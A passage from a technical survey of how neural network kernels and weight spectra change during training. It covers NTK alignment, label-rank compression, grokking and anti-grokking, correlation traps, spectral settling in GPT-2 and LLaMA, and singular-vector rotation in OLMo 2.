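K = c²XᵀX + FFᵀ/c²,

where c is the length of the output weight vector and F holds the network's outputs on the training examples. Once the network fits its data, F equals the labels, so the second term is perfectly aligned with them. If the first term dominates the top eigenvalue, the network can become less sharp by shrinking c. Halving c² halves the first term and doubles the second, which raises the alignment.

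Alignment can also finish growing before the loss starts to fall. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. They started networks from small weights and trained them on whitened data, in which the inputs vary equally in all directions. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones, the NTK aligned with the labels by about time 50, while the loss and the overall size of the kernel began to change only around time 300. In their linear theory, alignment takes time of order 1/s, where s is the strength of the target, and the loss starts to fall around (1/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ is the scale of the initial weights. With s = 1, the loss starts to fall at about 4.6 if σ = 0.1 and about 14 if σ = 0.001.

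After the alignment phase, the kernel grows but hardly rotates, and the trained network's predictions match those of regression with its final NTK. Someone whose first checkpoint came after the loss started to fall would see a kernel of constant shape and might well wrongly call the run lazy. The effect is weaker on unwhitened data, where the eigenvectors have to keep rotating while the loss falls.

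### Where in the spectrum a network is learning

Alignment uses the labels, which never change. Nikolaou and colleagues instead measure which eigenvalues matter for the errors that remain. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, which for the squared loss is the error vector up to a constant. Their spectral position is

Σₖ (share of g's squared length along eigenvector k) × (λₖ / sum of all eigenvalues).

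It lies between 0 and 1. At the start of training it would be 0.9 for the first kernel in the two-example table and 0.1 for the second.

The spectral position can be computed without building the kernel. The sum Σₖ λₖ(g·qₖ)², with qₖ the k-th eigenvector, equals the squared length of the ordinary gradient over the parameters, and the sum of the eigenvalues equals the total squared length of the per-example gradients of the output. Dividing the first sum by the second and by ‖g‖² gives the spectral position. Measuring it less than doubled the compute and memory needed for training.

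Nikolaou and colleagues trained Llama 2-style language models on simple stories, and networks that predict the next pixel on CIFAR-5M, a much larger dataset in the style of CIFAR-10. Spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in small models but kept falling in larger ones, which reached lower losses. The researchers use the term "spectral reach" for the ability to keep learning from ever smaller eigenvalues, and propose it as one reason larger models do better.

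Comparing fully trained networks with linear probes, in which only the last layer trains, shows what feature learning contributes. With frozen random layers, the sum of the NTK's eigenvalues stayed constant. In fully trained networks it grew, which offset about one order of magnitude of the fall in spectral position and kept the loss decreasing faster than it otherwise would have. Probes on frozen layers from a trained network also reached lower spectral positions than probes on random layers, for every model size and both datasets.

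A falling spectral position doesn't by itself show feature learning, because a fixed kernel produces one too. In the two-example case with labels (2, 0), the initial error splits equally between the eigenvectors, so spectral position starts at 0.5. By time 2 the fast component has almost gone and spectral position is 0.10, although K has not changed. Growth in the eigenvalue sum is the better sign, since a lazy network can't produce it. The link to model size could also run the other way, with a lower-loss model having simply learned more of the large-eigenvalue components. Nikolaou and colleagues argue against treating the fall as a side effect, but they accept that settling the mechanism would take experiments that intervene on the spectrum.

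### Compression to the rank of the labels

In a classifier with C output classes, long training with a penalty on large weights should leave the CK with at most C sizeable eigenvalues. Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, derive this from a model in which the last hidden layer's activations can move freely. The matrix Φ holds these activations, with a column for each training example. The output weights W have C rows, the matrix R holds the errors with a column for each output, and a penalty of strength μ shrinks the activations. Gradient descent then gives

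dΦ/dt = WᵀRᵀ − μΦ.

When training reaches a stationary point, the two terms cancel, so Φ = WᵀRᵀ/μ. The inner dimension of this product is C, so Φ and the kernel ΦᵀΦ both have rank at most C. This result does not depend on how fast each part trains.

For the squared loss the eigenvalues follow too. If λ is the strength of the penalty on W, an eigenvalue m of the label matrix YYᵀ produces the kernel eigenvalue

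√(λm/μ) − λ,

or zero if m is below λμ. With λ = μ = 0.5, label eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.16 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The weakest distinction in the labels disappears from the representation.

The exact values won't carry over to real networks, which have weight penalties rather than a penalty on activations and whose layers limit what Φ can be, but the compression does appear in practice. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, trained VGG-16 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, the CK of the last hidden layer had only about 100 significant eigenvalues, and test accuracy was 72.0%. Without it, the eigenvalues fell off slowly like a power law, and accuracy was 21.7%. The worse network had the slowly decaying spectrum here, whereas the better network had it in Wang and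 colleagues' two-class experiment. That experiment used the NTK rather than the CK, and a different network, so the shape of a kernel spectrum can't be interpreted the same way across settings.

The expected rank also depends on the training objective. In a simplified model of self-supervised learning, where a network learns from the structure of unlabelled data, Li and Huang find a kernel of high rank. Low rank is therefore not a general sign of a good representation. The derivation also does not require the labels to be correct.

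### Rich training without useful features

Nam and colleagues turn the compression into a score. They compare the CK with the kernel that the network would have if its last hidden layer contained only the information in its outputs. The score is one minus the centred alignment of the two kernels, so 0 means the strongest compression. They call such training rich, the opposite of lazy. The score uses neither labels nor accuracy, so one can then ask separately whether richness helped:

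| Network and dataset | Training | Test accuracy | Score (0 is richest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | true labels | 95.0% | 0.031 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | all labels shuffled | 9.5% | 0.034 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | all layers | 99.1% | 0.043 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | last layer only | 96.8% | 0.51 |

The network that memorised random labels changed its representation about as richly as the one that learned to recognise images. In the MNIST rows, the lazy network lost only about two percentage points.

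Rich training can also make a network generalise worse. Nam and colleagues wrote the correct label into the first ten pixels of each MNIST training image and a random label into the same pixels of each test image. A fully trained network relied on those pixels and generalised poorly. A network with only its last layer trained relied on the whole image and generalised better.

The distance between the initial and final kernel is a common but crude measure of feature learning. When Nam and colleagues trained a network with strong weight decay and a near-zero learning rate, the alignment between its initial and final CK dropped from 1.0 to 0.20, while accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of random guessing. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested the same kind of measure on the NTK. The measure did not distinguish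 true labels from shuffled ones for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It did on a synthetic task, but the difference vanished when they multiplied the network's output by 100, which barely affected the test error.

More feature learning can make predictions worse even when the labels are correct. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, varied the strength of feature learning by scaling the network's output, and trained every network to at least 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the best test accuracy of one network was 53.57% with the default scale and 59.76% with a scale sixteen times smaller, which strengthens feature learning. In every architecture they tried, accuracy fell again when they strengthened feature learning past the best setting. From their analysis of a two-layer network, they attribute this drop to over-alignment, in which neurons align too strongly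 with directions specific to the training sample. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports tasks on which networks do worse than their own linear approximations because the kernel changes during training.

In one case the mathematics shows exactly how an aligned spike can be useless. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how a single gradient step changes the kernel of each layer in a very wide linear network. If K is now the initial kernel, built from inner products of the inputs, the new one is

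K + κ(Ky)(Ky)ᵀ.

The strength κ grows with the squared learning rate and with depth, in the ratio 1, 5, 14, 30 for the first four layers. Every layer gains a spike that points towards the target, and the alignment rises. But ridge regression on the new kernel gives the old prediction multiplied by the same constant at every input, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the output would make the same decisions.

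The constant is at least 1, so the step undoes some of the shrinkage caused by the ridge penalty, but it also amplifies noise. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that the step never improves on the best-tuned initial kernel when the inputs vary equally in all directions, or when they vary most along a direction unrelated to the target. It can help when a high-variance direction in the data carries part of the target. With one example per five input dimensions and one direction with eleven times the variance of the others, they prove a gain for signal-to-noise ratios between about 0.13 and 0.48 if the step is large enough.

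### How the probe set alters the result

Since the researcher chooses the inputs on which to compute a kernel, the same network can give quite different readings.

The meaning of an alignment value depends first on the number of inputs, n. If the eigenvectors have no relation to the labels, the alignment is on average at most 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 inputs and 0.02 for 2,000. An alignment of 0.3 could therefore be chance with 10 inputs but is strong evidence of a relation with 2,000. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the NTK of a vision transformer on ten training points and found that it settled within about 200 of 800 epochs. Ten points give ten eigenvalues, which is enough to see that the kernel stops changing but too few to learn much about which functions the network can learn.

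Unbalanced labels can give an uninformative kernel high alignment. If 90% of the probe inputs have the label 1 and the rest −1, a kernel whose entries are all equal has an uncentred alignment of 0.64, even though it can't distinguish any two inputs. Centring the kernel or using a balanced probe set avoids this.

The most important factor is whether the network was trained on the probe inputs. A network that has memorised random labels can have a kernel that matches those labels on the training set, and only new inputs can show that the match does not generalise. Nam and colleagues therefore extend the CK's eigenvectors to new inputs. They estimate the eigenvectors from more training examples than the layer has neurons, then measure how much of the true target the leading ones capture on test data.

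Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, found that in networks with several outputs, each output's kernel aligns preferentially with that output's own target. The average of these kernels can therefore look less aligned than any one of them.

The probe set also limits which features can appear, because an eigenvector has one entry for each input. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) looked for known features in the eigenvectors of a small network trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Such networks solve this task with waves of different frequencies. The trained NTK had two blocks of 56 large eigenvalues each, and 56 is the number that two families of waves would need. The eigenvectors in the first block matched the waves in a and b almost perfectly, with an overlap of 27.5 out of 28 for one family,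 compared with 1.8 for random vectors. Those in the second block matched the waves in a + b almost as well.

But the first block matched its waves before training. Only the second block's match grew during training, so someone who looked only at the final kernel would have credited training with both matches. Lin also computed top eigenvectors for the language model Gemma-3-270M on short stories. These matched grammatical features better than the main directions of variation in the activations did, though features that the stories never use would not have shown up.

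### When a changed kernel is good evidence

A change in a kernel is stronger evidence of feature learning if it survives rescaling and centring, is larger than what random initialization and shuffled labels produce, and aligns the kernel more closely with the labels on inputs the network has not seen.

The most direct way to test whether learned features are useful is to measure how well they predict. Göring and colleagues define the feature-learning gap as the test error of regression with the initial NTK minus the test error of the trained network. Wang and colleagues made the same comparison with their lazy benchmark. When the NTK takes too much compute, one can take the last hidden layer before and after training, fit new output weights to each on fresh examples, and compare the errors. Each fit needs its own tuned ridge penalty, because a poorly tuned baseline can make even the uninformative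 spike of Bhandarkar and Hanin look like an improvement.

The gap between a network and its initial kernel depends on the amount of data as well as on the features. On synthetic staircase functions, whose terms build on one another, Göring and colleagues found that networks performed much better than their initial kernels after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet and its NTK performed similarly until about 10,000 examples. A network may therefore have learned features even if the gap is small at one sample size, since the initial kernel may be good enough for that much data.

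## Reading the order of events in a training run

A network's final spectrum does not show the order of events during training. Many claims about feature learning are about order, for instance that a network memorised its training data before finding the underlying rule, or that its spectrum settled before its loss did. It helps to start with a network simple enough that we can derive the whole time course of its training mathematically.

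### One mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function, so its output is W₂W₁x. The network can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the two weight matrices multiply each other.

Suppose the inputs are whitened. The task then reduces to one matrix, the sum of the outer products yxᵀ over the training examples. Its singular value decomposition splits the task into modes, each of which links one input direction to one output direction with a strength s. Suppose also that every mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, so that the modes don't interfere. Write a for the weight that carries a mode into the hidden layer and b for the weight that carries it out. The network has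 learned the mode when ab = s, and gradient descent with a small learning rate gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is one over the learning rate. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are tiny neither can grow fast. If they start equal, their product u = ab follows τ du/dt = 2u(s − u). The solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

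Because a = b, u is also an eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁, so the formula describes the growth of one eigenvalue in the spectrum. Setting u = s/2 gives the half-rise time, (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). From a start of u₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at (1/8) ln 399 ≈ 0.75τ, and a mode of strength 1 at (1/2) ln 99 ≈ 2.3τ. In units of τ:

| Mode strength | Half-rise time from u₀ = 0.01 | Half-rise time from u₀ = 10⁻⁶ | Time to go from 10% to 90% |
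|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 6.91 | 2.20 |

Smaller initial weights delay each mode's rise but don't change how long the rise takes. A plot of the whole run therefore shows a long pause followed by a sudden jump, although the network follows the same smooth equation throughout.

The weaker mode is hard to see in the loss curve. Each mode contributes (s − u)² to the squared error, so the mode of strength 4 accounts for 16 of the initial 17 units. Learning that mode reduces the loss by 94%, and learning the weaker one removes only the remaining 6%. In the spectrum, the weaker mode is a separate eigenvalue that rises from 0.01 to 1.

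Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear networks with small random initial weights and a tanh network on the same task. In the linear networks, modes compete for hidden directions at first. Both kinds of network followed the predicted curves reasonably well, with some delay. The researchers caution that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

The strongest-first order also depends on the optimiser. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) analyses spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon that takes a step of the same size in every direction of the update. In a two-layer linear network, each mode's singular value in each layer then grows at the same constant rate until it reaches its target, which is √s for a mode of strength s when the inputs are whitened. From a start of 0.1, the mode of strength 1 has to grow by 0.9 and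 the mode of strength 4 by 1.9, so the weaker mode finishes first. Ranking features by the order in which their spikes appear therefore requires knowing the optimiser.

### Unequal growth in vision, speech and language models

Real networks have nonlinear functions, unwhitened inputs and initial weights that are not close to zero. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports joint experiments that looked for unequal growth in these conditions. They used a VGG-16 image classifier, a UNet that generates images of digits, an LSTM (an older type of network for sequences) that recognises speech, and a small transformer language model. Most settings came from earlier papers, so the results should reflect ordinary practice.

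In all four networks, the large singular values grew disproportionately, and the effective rank (which Yunis defines as the entropy of the normalised singular values, divided by their number) fell in nearly every weight matrix. The large singular values also mattered most for performance. The loss stayed close to that of the full model when the experimenters deleted the smaller half of the singular values in every matrix except the last, but not when they deleted the larger half.

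The linear theory doesn't fully explain this pattern. It usually assumes that the output directions of one layer's matrix line up with the input directions of the next. In the real networks, this alignment was absent at the start, appeared weakly in the top directions early in training and then became more diffuse. Some spectral events also came from the training schedule. For example, the effective ranks of VGG-16 changed sharply when the learning rate dropped tenfold.

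Weight decay also lowers the effective rank, and can do so while the network learns nothing new. Decay alone shrinks all singular values by the same factor, which leaves the effective rank unchanged, but the gradient restores the directions that the loss depends on, so the others shrink relative to them. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has an effective rank of about 88. If decay halves the 99 small values while the gradient holds the large one at 10, the effective rank falls to about 72. In the experiments, stronger weight decay gave lower ranks in all four networks, and too much made the weights collapse.

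### Grokking and random labels

Some small networks fit their training data early, predict new data badly for a long time, and then start to generalise quite suddenly. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking. The training loss is close to zero throughout the delay, so monitoring it gives little warning of the change.

Yunis and co-authors reproduced grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition and in a 12-layer network that classified digits. In both, the validation loss dropped at the same time as the effective rank. Without weight decay, neither drop happened in modular addition within the training budget. When the transformer trained on 90% of the addition problems, again without weight decay, it generalised and its effective rank fell from the start. The link between low rank and generalisation therefore doesn't depend on weight decay.

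The timing doesn't show that the falling rank caused the generalisation. Nanda and colleagues had already found in 2023 that networks solve modular addition with a few waves, and weights that encode so few waves have low rank. So on this task, the rank falls because the network has found the rule. Yunis acknowledges this and points out that the digit classifier shows the same transition, although its solution is much harder to decode.

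A network can only memorise random labels, so training on them gives a useful comparison. In a fully connected network that reached zero training error in both cases, the middle layers had a much lower effective rank with true labels than with random ones. Neighbouring layers also stayed aligned with each other when the network was trained on true labels, but with random labels the alignment appeared and then vanished. A VGG network and an LSTM gave similar but weaker results, and the LSTM never fitted its random labels completely. Yunis suggests that images of the same class share structure, which a few directions can capture. With random labels, the network has no such structure to use.

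Nam and colleagues found that a network trained on shuffled labels compressed its last-layer representation almost as strongly as one trained on true labels. Middle-layer weights may therefore distinguish memorisation from learning where a kernel score fails, though the two studies used different networks. The comparison needs a second run on random labels, since no single rank value shows that a network has memorised.

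### When the spectrum of a language model settles

The loss of a language model typically drops steeply at first and then falls slowly for the rest of training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, looked for a corresponding change in the weights. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum, which removes the overall scale, and measured how much the normalised values changed from one step to the next.

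In GPT-2 Small, the movement peaked at about 0.01 within the first 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to about 4. After about step 1,000, the movement settled at roughly 0.0001 and the loss began to fall more slowly. The weights kept changing, and their cosine similarity with the final weights rose gradually, while the cosine similarity between the current and final singular values was soon close to 1. The other three models showed the same pattern.

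Part of the contrast between the two cosines comes from how they are computed. Two unrelated weight matrices have a cosine of about 0, but singular values are positive and sorted, so two lists of them usually have a high cosine. For example, the singular values of a large square noise matrix have a cosine of 0.85 with a list of equal numbers. The movement per step is better evidence because it isn't compared with the final state.

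Zhang and colleagues also prove that the spectrum must settle in a simplified transformer with one attention layer, one head and fixed output weights, trained by full-batch gradient descent from small initial weights. The argument has four steps:

1. A step with learning rate η, on a gradient no longer than G, moves a weight matrix by at most ηG.
2. The singular values move no further than the matrix does.
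3. Dividing the singular values by their sum S limits the movement of the normalised list of a d-by-d matrix to (1 + √d)ηG/S.
4. The weights keep growing, so S grows and the limit shrinks.

The proof assumes that the norm of every weight matrix grows at each training step, that the gradients stay bounded and don't vanish, and that no matrix comes close to losing rank. The first three steps of the proof would also hold for random updates of bounded size, so a settled spectrum need not reflect anything about learning. The same argument limits the relative change in the weights, so it doesn't explain why the spectrum settles before the weights.

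A second theorem connects the settled spectrum to the slow loss. It limits the decrease in loss per step to order εᵖ, with p above 2, where ε is the upper bound on spectral movement and is proportional to η divided by the weight norm. In the proof, once the correct answers have higher scores than the alternatives, larger weights make the model more confident and the gradient exponentially smaller. Growing weights therefore slow both the spectrum and the loss in this model, so the two can slow together without either causing the other.

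Language models in practice are also far from meeting the theorem's conditions, which require the model to give the correct answer the highest score at every position once its spectrum has settled. GPT-2 Small entered its slow phase at a loss of 4, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct next token. The learning-rate schedule could also contribute to the timing, because the LLaMA runs raised the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps and then lowered it.

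Three changes to the training settings give more direct evidence about cause:

| Change | Spectral movement | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate cut tenfold during GPT-2 Small training | falls at once | starts falling again |
| Weight decay added to LLaMA 0.5B | higher | lower after about 60,000 steps |
| Muon instead of Adam on GPT-2 Small | about ten times lower | lower |

The loss was better with a quieter spectrum in two cases and with a more active one in the third. Zhang and colleagues credit both the lower spectral ceiling after a learning-rate cut and the higher one under weight decay with improving the loss. If the ceiling limited progress, lowering it should have made the loss worse. The researchers conclude that spectral movement indicates when a model has entered its slow phase but does not measure performance. A network can also keep learning while its singular values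 stay fixed, by rotating its singular vectors.

### Anti-grokking and correlation traps

Most grokking experiments stop once the network generalises, but Prakash and Martin (2026) continued training past that point in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 images of digits for ten million steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed almost perfect. They call this collapse anti-grokking. Guessing would give 10%, so the network kept part of what it had learned.

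Prakash and Martin tracked two quantities in the hidden layers, the tail exponent α and the number of **correlation traps**. A trap is a spike in the eigenvalue spectrum that remains after the entries of a weight matrix are shuffled. To count traps, they fitted a Marchenko–Pastur bulk to the shuffled matrix's spectrum and counted the eigenvalues clearly beyond its edge.

| | Memorised only (10⁵ steps) | Best test accuracy (10⁶ steps) | After the collapse (10⁷ steps) |
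|---|---|---|---|
| α, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| α, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Traps with weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Traps with weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With weight decay, accuracy also fell much less. The counts differ between a network that hasn't yet generalised and one that has stopped generalising, although both have high training accuracy and poor test accuracy. A record of test accuracy during training is enough to tell them apart, so the method is mainly useful for a finished model whose training history is unknown.

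α is a weaker signal. The theory behind it, a later version of Martin and Mahoney's, puts the ideal value at 2 and treats lower values as overfitting. But the average α was 2.9 when test accuracy peaked. Prakash and Martin call the fall below 2 an early warning, yet they also report that it came just after the drop in accuracy. An α of 0.9 is odd as well, because the Hill estimator always gives a value above 1. The software presumably adjusted the fit in some way, which makes these values hard to compare with those from other studies. In a transformer trained on modular addition, α moved in the opposite direction. It was about 2 in the embedding layer at peak accuracy and rose to about 3.1 during the collapse.

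Like a heavy tail, a spike that survives shuffling must come from the values of individual weights, and a few very large weights are enough to produce one. In the 784-by-200 first layer, a single weight about 20 times the standard deviation of the others would create a spike wherever the shuffle put it. Extreme weights appeared in all three layers during the collapse. Adam may contribute to this because it keeps taking substantial steps even when the gradients are tiny.

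In a follow-up from May 2026, Prakash and Martin edited the weights of a collapsed network to test simpler explanations, then counted the traps again over 50 shuffles. K is the number of traps in a layer:

| Edit | Traps remaining in all layers |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 |
| Subtract each layer's mean weight | 36.4 |
| Adjust the K largest weights, with the same total squared change as removing the traps | 37.6 |
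| Set the K largest weights to zero | 22.8 |

A nonzero mean explains almost none of the traps, but setting the largest weights to zero removes 40% of them. Prakash and Martin conclude that the traps involve more than a few large weights. A broad tail of large weights could also produce this result, because removing the largest ones lowers the estimated noise level, which makes the next largest stand out.

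They also tested whether traps harm predictions. They removed a trap by deleting its singular direction from the shuffled matrix, then reversing the shuffle. Some traps lowered test accuracy, some supported useful predictions, and others had no effect. Starting from the collapsed network, which had 50.3% test accuracy, they trained for 3,000 more epochs in three ways. Test accuracy ended at 50.8% with ordinary training, 58.9% with repeated edits to the largest weights, and 64.5% with trap removal. Traps therefore contribute to the collapse, but the cruder method of editing the largest weights produced more than half the gain of trap removal, and neither method restored the accuracy the network had lost.

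The counts vary a lot. One analysis found an average of 8.5 traps in the two hidden layers, whereas the table of edits begins with 38 across three layers, the third of which has only ten eigenvalues. One analysis found no traps at the best checkpoint, while another, which covered several checkpoints per phase, found an average of 2.3 during successful generalisation. A small nonzero count is therefore not a reliable warning sign.

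The pattern recurred in two transformers. In the one trained on modular addition, Prakash and Martin found no traps in the first two phases and three to seven in each of the eight weight matrices during the collapse. In the other, an eight-layer GPT-2-style model that combined facts from an artificial knowledge graph, traps appeared around when the test loss began to rise.

All three tasks are small and the training is extreme. Ten million steps with 200 images each amounts to two million passes over the 1,000 digits, while a large language model sees most of its training text only a few times. Prakash and Martin found many traps in the published weights of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but they had no evidence that these traps harm the models. They treat the traps only as a reason for further testing and advise against using trap counts as a general score for quality or safety.

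### Does the spectral event come first?

In solvable models, a spectral event can come before or after a change in the loss. In the networks that Atanasov and colleagues initialized with small weights, the kernel aligned with the labels well before the loss fell. In the linear model of Park and colleagues, a spike appeared only after the loss had dropped by more than three quarters. In a real network, the apparent order depends heavily on how one defines each event.

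The single mode of strength 1 shows how easily a false lead can arise. Its loss, (1 − u)², is a function of its eigenvalue u, so neither can lead the other. Starting from u₀ = 0.01, the loss has fallen by half at 1.87τ, while the eigenvalue reaches 10% of its final size at 1.20τ and 90% at 3.40τ. Someone who dates the spectral event from the 10% point, when the eigenvalue becomes visible, will report that the spectrum leads the loss, and someone who dates it from the 90% point, when the eigenvalue has settled, will report that it follows.

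Investigators should fix the thresholds for dating the spike and the drop in loss before they look at the runs. They could date the spike to the first of three consecutive checkpoints at which the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds the largest eigenvalue of each of 100 shuffled copies, a practical counterpart of the BBP time. They could date the drop in loss to the step at which the validation loss has fallen halfway from its plateau to its final value. Repeating the analysis at a quarter and three quarters of the drop shows whether the order of events depends on that threshold. If investigators smooth the loss curve, they should smooth the spectral curve in the same way, because a moving average shifts the apparent time of an event.

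To detect which of two events came first, checkpoints must be closer together than the gap between the events. In GPT-2 Small the spectrum settled near step 1,000, so checkpoints every 1,000 steps were too far apart to determine whether it settled before or after the loss slowed. Measuring every 10 steps for the first 2,000 steps would take 200 checkpoints. The singular values of the model's 72 main weight matrices take about 220 kilobytes per checkpoint, or 44 megabytes for all 200, while a single copy of the weights takes about 500 megabytes.

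Grokking unfolds over a wide range of timescales, and checkpoints saved each time the step count doubles are too far apart to time it precisely. With a ratio of 1.1 between successive checkpoints, about 97 of them cover the range from 1,000 to 10 million steps. The checkpoints in the table of anti-grokking phases are a factor of ten apart, which is enough to separate the phases but not to show whether traps appear before accuracy begins to fall. One way to get finer timing without saving dense checkpoints throughout training is to find the event in a first run, then repeat the run with the same seed and save checkpoints densely around it.

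The order should also hold across random seeds. For each seed, one subtracts the time of the loss event from the time of the spectral event and reports every difference. If neither event tended to come first, the order would be the same in every seed about 3% of the time with six seeds and 25% of the time with three. Averaging the curves first is a mistake because seeds grok at different times, so the average turns several sharp transitions into one gradual slope. For this reason, Yunis plots a single seed for modular addition and gives the average separately.

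Even if the spectrum consistently settles before the loss slows, the two events can have a shared cause, such as the learning-rate schedule or the growth of the weights. To check the schedule, one can double the length of the warm-up and see whether both events move together. To check the weights, one can hold the norm of each matrix constant during training. If the loss still slows at the same point while the spectrum takes longer to settle, the settling did not cause the slowdown.

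## Checking the singular vectors

Training can change what a layer does by rotating its singular vectors while its singular values stay the same. Spike counts, stable ranks and tail exponents are computed from the singular values, so they do not change either. Showing that a layer has learned a particular feature therefore requires examining the vectors.

### Two matrices with one spectrum

Suppose we rotate a layer's inputs before they reach W and rotate its outputs afterwards. The new matrix is W′ = QWR, where Q and R are rotations, so QᵀQ and RRᵀ both equal the identity. Then

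W′ᵀW′ = RᵀWᵀQᵀQWR = Rᵀ(WᵀW)R.

Replacing W with WR, where R is orthogonal, changes WᵀW to RᵀWᵀWR. If v is an eigenvector of WᵀW with eigenvalue λ, then (RᵀWᵀWR)Rᵀv = RᵀWᵀWv = λRᵀv. Both matrices therefore have the same eigenvalues, but the input direction for λ has moved from v to Rᵀv.

The matrices diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3), which have the listed numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, have the same spectrum, {9, 1}. A quarter turn on each side changes the first into the second. Suppose the first input determines the label, the second is noise of the same variance, and the next layer adds the two outputs. The useful input then supplies 90% of the variance of the sum with diag(3, 1), but 10% with diag(1, 3).

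### What else one layer's spectrum omits

The spectrum of a layer also doesn't show how the layer connects to its neighbours. Two successive linear layers that both equal diag(3, 1) multiply to diag(9, 1), which strongly favours one direction. If the second layer is diag(1, 3) instead, its spectrum is the same, but the product is diag(3, 3), which favours no direction. In general, the second layer's input direction vᵢ picks up the first layer's output direction uⱼ in proportion to the inner product vᵢ·uⱼ, which neither spectrum contains.

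The effect of a large singular value also depends on the nonlinear function that follows the layer. Suppose a layer has one large singular value, 3, with input direction v and output direction (1, 0). A unit input along v produces 3 at the first neuron, and a ReLU passes it on. If the output direction is (−1, 0), the same input produces −3 and the ReLU returns zero.

The spectrum can also change while the function stays the same. Because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z), doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it doesn't change any prediction. Doing this to the second neuron turns diag(3, 1) into diag(3, 2) and raises the stable rank from 1.11 to 1.44.

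The singular values also don't indicate whether a direction means anything to a person. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) looked for such meanings in CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one shared space, where a direction from the image network can be compared with the representation of a phrase. For each attention head in the last four layers, they decomposed the matrix that determines what the head reads and writes, and approximated each singular vector by a positive combination of a few phrases. The phrases for one head's leading direction included "pink red" and "red telephone", and those for another's included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

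The algorithm favors phrases that resemble those it has already chosen, so some of this coherence comes from the method. Better evidence is that Gentile and colleagues reduced the model's reliance on misleading cues by strengthening or weakening individual directions, without retraining. The method needs a model that shares a space with text, and most networks don't.

### Continued pretraining in OLMo 2

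Borodin and colleagues tracked both singular values and singular vectors in language models during two stages of training. They trained OLMo 2 models with 1 billion parameters on 20, 100 or 400 billion tokens of web text. They also used published checkpoints with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. They then continued pretraining on mathematics, instructions, code or general text, usually for 20 billion tokens.

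After 20 billion tokens of the first stage, the spectra of the attention heads had begun to form a power-law tail. From 100 billion tokens onwards, they developed outliers and several narrow peaks, so neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power law with a single tail exponent described them. The larger models showed the same structure.

The feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, stayed closer to a power law, but the fit still got worse with more pretraining while the models got better. Borodin and colleagues conclude that a power-law tail is necessary for better performance but not sufficient. Their evidence supports only the claim that it is not sufficient, because all their models had a tail by 20 billion tokens, so there was no good model without one to compare.

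As noted earlier, continued pretraining turned the singular vectors but barely changed the singular values. The vectors turned further for mathematics and instructions than for general text. To put the old singular values back, Borodin and colleagues built hybrid matrices,

U_new Σ_old V_newᵀ,

with the vectors of the model after its mathematics training and the singular values from before it. They did this for every attention head and feed-forward matrix. Since accuracy on GSM8K, their set of school-level maths problems, stayed the same, the model's new ability did not depend on the changes in its singular values. But the old and new values were nearly equal, so the swap was a small edit. It does not show that singular values are unimportant, since shuffling all of them among the directions had ruined the model.

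The vectors that turned most belonged to singular values inside the narrow peaks. Borodin and colleagues suspect that this structure helps a model adapt quickly. A simpler explanation may be that singular vectors turn easily when their singular values are close together. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(1, 1.01) changes the matrix by about 1% but turns its singular vectors by 32 degrees. The singular values in a narrow peak are nearly equal, so even a small, meaningless update would turn their vectors more than others. Measuring how far a peak's whole subspace turns, with the principal angles that Wang and colleagues used, would avoid this problem.

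#### Which attention heads matter

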